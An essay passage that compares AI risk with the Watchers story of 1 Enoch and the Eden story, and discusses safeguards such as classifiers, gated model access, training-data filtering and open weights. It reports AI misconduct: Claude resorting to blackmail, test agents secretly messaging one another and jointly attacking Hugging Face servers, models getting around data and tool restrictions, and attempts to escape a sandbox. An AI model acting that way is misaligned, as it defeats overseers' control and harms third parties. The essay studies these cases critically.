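Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and made it public on July 28. The designers had withdrawn the scheme by August 3, according to Wetmore's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026). Wetmore considers this good news because the review process caught the flaw before anyone relied on HAWK. That is fair, but finding a similar flaw in a system already in use would give attackers an opening until its owners replaced it.

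AI models have also broken schemes other than HAWK. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in a set of 191 code-breaking tasks, five models each broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes and between six and twelve of the full-strength ones. People may struggle to check such results as fast as AI produces them. Mythos took a week to find an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

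### Refusals and filters

Developers usually train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Many also use classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic has a particular reason to use them because it already treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, says that Fable has extra safeguards to block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks.

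In the hacking trial, refusals slowed people down more than they stopped them. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of their AI users gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards, and drew the harsher conclusion that safeguards hardly reduce misuse.

That conclusion goes beyond their evidence. Some of the test material was designed to avoid explicit hazards, so many questions may never have triggered a refusal. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under a stricter safety level than its earlier models. The finding is a serious criticism of the safeguards of mid-2025, but it can't show how well the filters of late 2026 work.

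Filters also block harmless work, because a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner can ask the same question. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce such mistakes, while still barring virology and toxicology. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five worrying cases in which scientists had used Claude for biological research. Their expertise would have made it hard to tell from their questions alone whether they meant harm. Gounder also points out that Anthropic stepped in although no law required it to.

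Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers might deter people better than refusals, since someone who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere. But an honest scientist given such an answer could waste months on it or have an accident, and users would have reason to distrust all the model's other answers.

### Stronger models for selected users

Another method is to decide who may use a model instead of judging each question. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos.

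This helps researchers whose work the filters would otherwise block, and it gives defenders time to repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tools. But it depends on good vetting, and an approved organisation can still employ a dishonest person. The head start may also be short. Sperisen and colleagues note that while attention was on the restricted Mythos Preview, publicly available models were already solving attacks that had defeated most people only months earlier.

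### Removing material from training data

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing material related to biological weapons from the text used to train small models. These models had much less knowledge of the subject than models trained on unfiltered text, but performed as well on unrelated subjects. The missing knowledge was also hard to restore, even with 10,000 steps of further training. But the models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

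Filtering therefore works best against a model that repeats what it has read. It could not have prevented the attack on HAWK, because nobody had written that attack down. Filtering also takes knowledge away from every user. Since Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, Anthropic couldn't filter virology out of Fable without also removing it for the approved scientists who use Mythos.

### Open weights

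Most of these safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work, for anyone to download. Outside researchers can then examine the model, and hospitals or companies can run it without sending private data to anyone. But users can train it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and they can leave out the classifiers. When people run the model on their own computers, the developer can't see what they ask or cut off those who misuse it.

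Filtering the training data is the main safeguard that stays with a downloaded model, and the experiment in *Deep Ignorance* suggests that its effect is fairly hard to undo. A determined user could still give the model the documents that were filtered out.

Developers of open models also have to judge the danger correctly before release, which the hacking studies suggest is difficult. A model that gives a novice little help as a chatbot may become much more capable when someone connects it to better tools. A company that runs the model on its own computers can then tighten the filters or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

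## Does the Watchers story fit AI better than Eden?

Published weights are like the Watchers' lessons in that nobody can take them back. The same is true of a printed book, so that likeness alone doesn't make AI a Watcher. The full argument for the comparison has five premises:

1. The teacher knows more than the pupil.
2. It passes on skills that the pupil could not soon have gained alone.
3. It has no right to pass them on.
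4. The harm comes through what the pupil does with them.
5. Nobody can recall the knowledge afterwards.

If all five hold, a chatbot is to its user roughly what Asael was to the people he taught. But some are much weaker than others, and some fit the Eden story just as well.

### Testing the premises

Having superior knowledge doesn't make AI more like the Watchers than like the serpent in Eden. An AI model knows more about viruses than most of the people who might ask it about them, but the serpent also knows something that Eve doesn't, and most of what it tells her is true. AI models also make mistakes, and bad advice held back some of the novices in the laboratory trial, whereas nobody in 1 Enoch complains about the swords Asael taught people to make. But a teacher only has to know more than the pupil, and in Charles's translation of 16:3 the Watchers had not yet learned all the mysteries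 either.

It is harder to show that pupils could not soon have gained the skills on their own. Both groups in the trial by Hong and colleagues rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A video can convey some of the tacit knowledge that written advice leaves out. But AI seemed to make it easier for novices to get started. The ten people who took the written and multiple-choice tests for Zhang and colleagues came from fields such as English, philosophy and political science. They would be very unlikely to have mastered virology in the two months they spent on the tests, though getting answers from a model doesn't mean they gained the skill.

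Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) defines uplift as how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have caused without it, and considers the speed, scale and depth of their attacks. Speed matters because a skill that a criminal would have needed five years to learn is a new danger if AI supplies it in a week. In the attack on HAWK, the model also found something that no expert had known. An ancient reader could also have doubted that people needed Asael to teach them metalworking, since Tubal-cain forges bronze and iron in Genesis 4:22 without any angel's help.

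The story's claim that the teachers had no right to teach fits AI worst, because developers permit most of what their models teach. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added safeguards against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Claude 4 You*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes the company as saying these should make the model refuse questions only on "a very narrow set of topics". A model that explains the phases of the moon with its maker's permission is closer to Uriel, who taught Enoch the calendar, than to the Watcher Sahriel.

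A defender of the analogy could apply the premise only to the forbidden topics. The premise would then cover a small part of what models do, though that part includes weapons. Or the defender could ask who gave the developers their authority. In 1 Enoch the secrets belong to heaven, so God can decide who learns them. A company owns its model but not the science the model has learned, and nobody appointed the company to decide who may study virology.

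"Forbidden" may suit AI better in the sense of "too early" than "without authority". The scientist Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, asks whether people will discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. He argues that whether something is such a recipe depends partly on the order in which technologies arrive. An effective missile shield, for example, makes more difference if it comes before many countries have long-range missiles. A company that gives a powerful model to defenders first therefore acts less like Asael than like Clement of Alexandria's loyal angels, who kept their secrets until the proper time.

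The premise about how the pupil uses the teaching is much stronger. Anthropic's threat report covers people who misused Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. It argues that attackers working faster, on more targets and with fewer resources at every stage are a greater danger than AI finding weaknesses in bulk. Nielsen argues more broadly that, with future systems far more capable than people, how much power a system gives its user or itself matters more than whether it rebels. An entirely obedient system could do enormous damage for a doomsday cult.

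AI agents complicate this, because a user who sends an agent to break into a network may learn nothing, and is then more a customer than a pupil. But the customer chose the target and is still responsible for the attack, much as someone who hires a swordsman is responsible for the killing. Eden has no equivalent, because Eve doesn't hurt anyone with her knowledge of good and evil, and the pain and hard work that follow are God's sentence on the couple. On this point the Watchers story clearly fits AI better.

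A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but users still remember what they learned or keep the files, and they can pass on either. Adam and Eve can't unlearn what they know either, so the premise that knowledge can't be taken back partly fits Eden as well. But Asael's pupils can make more swords and teach other smiths, while Genesis never shows Adam and Eve teaching anyone what they learned from the fruit.

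### Pupils who taught their teacher

The Watchers bring their secrets from heaven, but people build AI and train it on human writing, so much of what it teaches people came from them first. Some of the models' bad behaviour may have come from the same source. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic investigated why Claude had chosen to blackmail. The company concluded that the original source was internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. That presumably includes essays comparing AI to fallen angels.

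The objection is correct about humanity, but less so about individual users. Virologists wrote the papers that a model learned from, but the person asking it for help may never have read one. A medical student is still a pupil even though the professor learned from other people's books. With HAWK, the model went beyond anything its human teachers had written.

This reply preserves the relationship between teacher and pupil, but not the story's explanation of where evil comes from. Della Subin writes that in Enoch, evil comes from "someplace foreign and far away from humankind". Anyone who uses the story to treat AI as an invader forgets that humans made it.

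The Watchers also came uninvited, whereas a chatbot usually waits for a question. Verse 9:6 of *The Book of the Watchers* seems to reduce this difference, because people there "were striving to learn" the heavenly mysteries. But Nickelsburg reconstructed those words, and wanting knowledge isn't the same as inviting Asael to teach it. Users ask a chatbot for knowledge, but most of them had no say in whether companies built it.

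The request still affects who is to blame. Someone who asks a chatbot how to make a poison already has a purpose, while nothing in chapter 7 suggests that the women wanted to learn sorcery before they married the angels. Eden fits AI no better on this point, since the serpent starts the conversation with Eve.

Another objection is that the angels desired women, while AI has no such desire. Cainan learned from an inscribed rock, so a teacher needs no will, but desire explains why the Watchers came down, and the AI version needs some other reason. That reason can be the developers' desire for money, prestige or scientific progress, which they pursue by building a model that is useful to as many people as possible. Some of what makes the model useful also makes it dangerous. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques are too closely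 related for anyone to have the former without the latter.

That resembles chapters 6 and 7, where the angels want wives and the lessons are a by-product. So the Watchers story can fit AI without an evil AI that plans to corrupt people. But someone must have a motive, so it's worth asking whether the model is the right character to compare with the angels.

### Who plays the Watchers

If the model is Asael, the story explains how a dangerous skill passes from a source to a person who lacks it, and how the damage grows as that person uses it. It explains much less about guilt, because God condemns Asael as someone who could have kept quiet. If a model can't choose in that way, blaming it for "all the sins" would let its developers and users escape responsibility.

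Casting the developers as the Watchers solves that problem, because developers have desires, make plans and can answer for what they release. The model then corresponds to what the Watchers brought down. Shemihazah feared being the only one to go ahead, so the angels swore an oath on Mount Hermon to act together. An AI company may instead fear being the only one to stop, and companies could in principle promise one another to wait.

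In this version, governments come closest to filling God's role. In 1 Enoch 9:11, the archangels complain about God's inaction, much as a frustrated safety researcher might complain about regulators.

However, developers live on earth like everyone else and would suffer from the same epidemic or cyberattack. They also try to stop their models from teaching certain things, whereas Asael doesn't restrict what he teaches, and the Watchers ask for mercy only after God has condemned them. The comparison to the Watchers fits a developer who releases a model without caring what it can do better than one who tests the model and restricts some of its abilities.

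The giants are a less obvious match for AI models, but a surprisingly good one. In 7:3 they devour "the labor of all the sons of men", and people can't produce enough to feed them. AI models also take in the written work of millions of people, and they need large amounts of electricity and computing equipment. In the next verse the giants start to kill people, so a reader who fears that AI will take over human work and then turn on its makers can find both steps here. Quay, in Catholic Exchange, instead compared the giants to people who have merged with AI.

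The giants also suit a technology made partly from human material. They have heavenly fathers and human mothers, just as a model combines a company's engineering with other people's writing. Casting the model as a giant rather than as Asael therefore better answers the objection that the pupils taught the teacher. The giants' spirits also remain on earth after their bodies die, much as downloaded copies of a model remain in use after a company withdraws it. But the giants never teach anyone, so this casting fits worries about jobs, resources and loss of control, but not the worry that a novice will learn to make a weapon.

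Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, instead casts a crowd of AI agents as the Watchers. He discusses an incident during OpenAI's cybersecurity tests that METR and Redwood Research, two groups that research AI risks, studied. Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave one another messages. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 later took part in an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They developed rules for claiming resources and stopping work, and pressed one another to keep promises. One agent wrote "We should obey collective" when considering whether to risk its own task for the group.

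Grinbaum focuses on the Watchers' oath rather than their teaching. The AI agents' group developed its rules over thousands of exchanges, and no agent founded it with a single message. Nobody can read all the exchanges, so people condense them into a story with a beginning, as 1 Enoch does with the oath on Mount Hermon. Grinbaum calls this a "Hermon moment". He doesn't argue that the agents were conscious or that their group could bear responsibility as a person does. He also notes that the words they used to organise themselves, such as "commitment", "veto" and "sacrifice", came from their training data.

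His warning about leaders also applies to the ancient story. One agent assigned many tasks and seemed to be in charge, but it was not the main coordinator of the attack. People looking back may blame the most visible figure, as God blames Asael in 10:8 although Shemihazah was the leader. But the agents mostly taught each other rather than humans, so the comparison explains how the Watchers organised themselves but not how they taught people forbidden arts.

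### The best case for Eden

The Eden story can apply to AI in two different ways. In one, people are Adam and Eve, and they choose a benefit despite a warning. Their reasons for wanting AI are as good as Eve's were for wanting the fruit. Adam and Eve also passed on the blame, much as a company might blame a user and the user might blame the chatbot.

This version has two advantages over the Watchers story. It keeps people responsible for something they made and chose to use, whereas Della Subin thinks Enoch "appears to exonerate mankind". It also shows how a few people's choice can change life for everyone, including those who never wanted AI, just as Adam and Eve's descendants are born outside the garden without having eaten the fruit.

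AI has no equivalent of Eden's single forbidden tree, and no authority that everyone accepts has banned it. People adopt it gradually, in many different uses, most of them harmless. In Eden, God punishes Adam and Eve, whereas the dangers of AI come from what people and machines do. Della Subin quotes VanderKam's remark that the Genesis account of evil "protects the reputation of heaven". Casting users as Adam and Eve and AI companies as God risks protecting the companies' reputations in the same way.

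The other version, in which the model is the creature and the developer is its maker, is stronger. In Genesis 2:16–17, God permits the fruit of every tree except one and gives the rule in advance. Anthropic described its safeguards similarly, as allowing almost everything and ruling out a narrow set of topics. This wide permission, which weakens the Watchers comparison, is part of the Eden story. The serpent corresponds to the user who persuades a model that its rule doesn't really apply.

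Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, uses the same verses as a deliberately limited analogy for AI agents. Under Ahn's principle, an agent must not take actions with consequences in the outside world unless someone has authorised them beforehand. The proposed system has several parts:

- an independent monitor that checks the agent against the rules
- a gate that every action has to pass through
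- a safe state for the agent to fall back to
- records that are hard to alter
- a human who must approve any restart

Ahn presents this as a design for others to evaluate and reports no working version or tests.

The gate also departs from Genesis, where nothing stops Eve from taking the fruit. God gives a rule and a warning, then deals with the result. Ahn's design assumes that a rule isn't enough. That is a sensible lesson to draw from the story, but God doesn't apply it to the forbidden tree.

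The main weakness of the Eden version is that it treats disobedience as the only danger. If a model helps a customer build a weapon and its developer never made a rule against it, the model hasn't disobeyed. Nielsen's obedient system would be innocent by Eden's standard even if a doomsday cult used it. The Watchers story fits better here because people suffer from the swords and the giants whether or not anyone told Asael in advance to keep quiet.

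### Three cases

The two stories lead to different answers when applied to particular events. In the table's Eden version, the model takes the role of the creature, except in the first case, where the person asking for help fits that role better.

| Case | Story | Who is at fault? | How does the harm spread? | What remedy follows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot coaches a novice towards a weapon | Watchers | The teacher first, then the pupil | The pupil uses the skill and can teach others | Stop the teacher and repair the damage |
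| | Eden | The person who wanted something forbidden | Everyone shares the penalty | Shut the person out |
| A model finds an unknown security flaw | Watchers | Anyone who reveals it without permission | Attackers learn how to use it | Silence the source and warn the likely victims |
| | Eden | Nobody, unless the model broke a rule | No clear route | None |
| An agent works around a restriction | Watchers | The agent that left its proper place | Through the agent's own actions | Confine the agent |
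| | Eden | The agent that broke a known rule | Through the penalty for breaking it | Remove it and guard what it might reach next |

The Watchers story best fits the case of a chatbot teaching a novice. In both, a teacher passes on a skill that the pupil uses to harm others, and the story treats the teacher as part of the cause. But it also puts the teacher first in the order of blame, which is wrong for a novice who sets out to make a weapon. That person is guilty before the lesson begins, and a court would probably consider them first. Asael's pupils have no such plan, so the story better suits a curious user who later misuses a skill than one who wanted a weapon from the start.

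A previously unknown security flaw in HAWK shows how the Watchers story can mislead. The story's main lesson would be that revealing the flaw was a crime, but Anthropic warned HAWK's designers before anyone relied on the scheme. That is more like Sariel warning Noah about the flood in time for him to prepare. Asael would be the right comparison if someone had instead sold the flaw to criminals. Eden adds very little in either case, because a discovery can be dangerous even if no one broke a rule to make it.

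Eden fits better than the Watchers when an AI agent works around a restriction. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases with minimal real-world impact in which Claude took actions it should not have taken, including getting around restrictions on data and tools. In these cases, as in Eden, a creature crosses a boundary that its maker set. The Watchers also leave their proper place, and God reproaches them for it in 15:3, but their story is distinctive because they teach forbidden arts, and nobody learns a forbidden art in these cases.

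The Eden story can make an AI agent look more independent than it is. Whoever set up a weak restriction, or gave the agent more access than it needed, shares the fault. Readers of Genesis have long asked why God put the tree within reach, and it is easier to ask a company why it gave an agent access to something the agent wasn't supposed to use.

### Ancient remedies and modern safeguards

The binding of the Watchers has a fairly close modern counterpart. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a classifier that detects when a model aggressively tests the limits of a closed test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. It acts sooner than God does in 1 Enoch, where Raphael binds Asael only after the earth is desolate. But the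 classifier ends only one task, and the model can start another the same day, whereas Asael stays bound until the last judgment.

Unlike God's chains, an AI safeguard can also fail because somebody gets a setting wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic gave roughly 50,000 contractors access to its models with the filters switched off, because of an option meant only for internal use. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of their checks were inadequate. According to Anthropic, before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

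The option had also turned off the records of flagged conversations, so finding those conversations later meant going back to the raw transcripts. In 9:5 the archangels tell God that nothing can be hidden from him, but human supervisors see only what their systems record, so they need a way to discover that a filter has stopped working. Binding would be even harder with open weights, because every downloaded copy would need its own restraint and its owner would have to want one.

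Removing dangerous material from training data goes further than anything God does in 1 Enoch, where he never erases the forbidden arts. The nearest parallel is 16:3, where, in Nickelsburg's text, heaven revealed no mystery to the Watchers but they learned a stolen one. Similarly, a model trained on filtered text can still use dangerous information if someone gives it the missing documents.

1 Enoch is least helpful on repair, since God orders Raphael to heal the earth but the text gives no method. Noah's book of remedies in Jubilees is more practical. Software patches and vaccines work in a similar way. They leave the dangerous knowledge in the world but make it less useful to an attacker. Nielsen points out that a germ can be deadly to one population and harmless to another that has enough immunity. Neither Eden nor the Book of the Watchers includes such a defence, apart from Noah's preparations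 for the flood.

Eden suggests one remedy that the Watchers story lacks. God leaves the couple with their knowledge but guards the tree of life so that they can't eat from it and live forever. A developer does something similar when it restricts its strongest model to approved users. It can't undo what people learned from earlier models, but it can decide who gets access to the next one. Unlike God in Genesis, though, a developer has competitors who may be building similar models.

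Developers can also try to reform the teacher, which God refuses to consider for the Watchers. He rejects their petition, and in the end human beings, not the angels, become righteous. Anthropic says it has completely removed the blackmailing behaviour from its newer models. But a test shows only how a model behaves in the situations the test's designers thought to include, so developers still have reason to keep the filters on after retraining a model.
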